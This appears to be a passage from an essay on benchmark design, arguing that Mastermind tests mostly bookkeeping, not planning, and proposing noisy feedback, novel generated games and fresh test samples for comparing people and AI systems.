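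VERSES could have used the same approach with Mastermind. The game's answers are exact, although VERSES staff called it a "fuzzy problem". Suppose each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong. After five answers, a program that crosses out every code that doesn't fit would have crossed out the right code 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. A Bayesian program would only lower that code's probability, and could raise it again as more answers came in. If Genius beat simple elimination on this version, that would be evidence that its handling of uncertainty was useful.

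### Choosing a game that measures planning

A game can require careful thought and still be a poor test of planning. Before using a game to test planning, researchers should measure how much planning helps by comparing a player that never looks ahead with the best possible player. In Mastermind, choosing at random among the codes that fit the feedback so far takes 4.64 guesses on average, and perfect play takes 4.34. Looking ahead saves only about 0.3 guesses and rarely affects whether a player wins within a ten-guess limit. Mastermind mostly tests whether a player can keep track of what the feedback implies.

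A good game also allows the scores of people and machines to differ. If every serious entrant wins, or if a short published procedure plays almost perfectly, the score is weak evidence about their planning. It helps if the tester can increase the number of steps a player has to think ahead without changing anything else, because the scores then form a curve showing where each player starts to fail. Adding positions to Mastermind doesn't quite achieve this, since it also increases the number of possibilities to remember.

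The need for fast reactions can also make it hard to tell how well a player plans. In Frostbite, the player must plan how to build an igloo but also time jumps between moving ice floes, and each useful jump earns a reward. Those small rewards reveal the subgoals that a planner would otherwise have to find. A turn-based game with no time limit and a reward only at the end avoids both problems.

The game should be unfamiliar to the players and to the developers. Mastermind has sold more than 55 million copies, and strategies for it have been in print since 1976, so both a person and a language model may already know a method. A newly written game removes this advantage, though people would still have general knowledge of games. Access to past moves also matters, because players can see every earlier guess on the Mastermind board, and a program that had to remember them unaided would be at a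 disadvantage.

Finally, the rules and goals should be easy to change, so that testers can check whether a player adapts on its first move. The 121 board games of Collins and colleagues come close to this, but they all resemble tic-tac-toe. A program that generated more varied games would let outsiders draw a fresh sample after both sides had frozen their systems. If one side then won all 59 games in a sample, that would be good evidence that it wins at least 95% of the program's games, though not of games unlike them.
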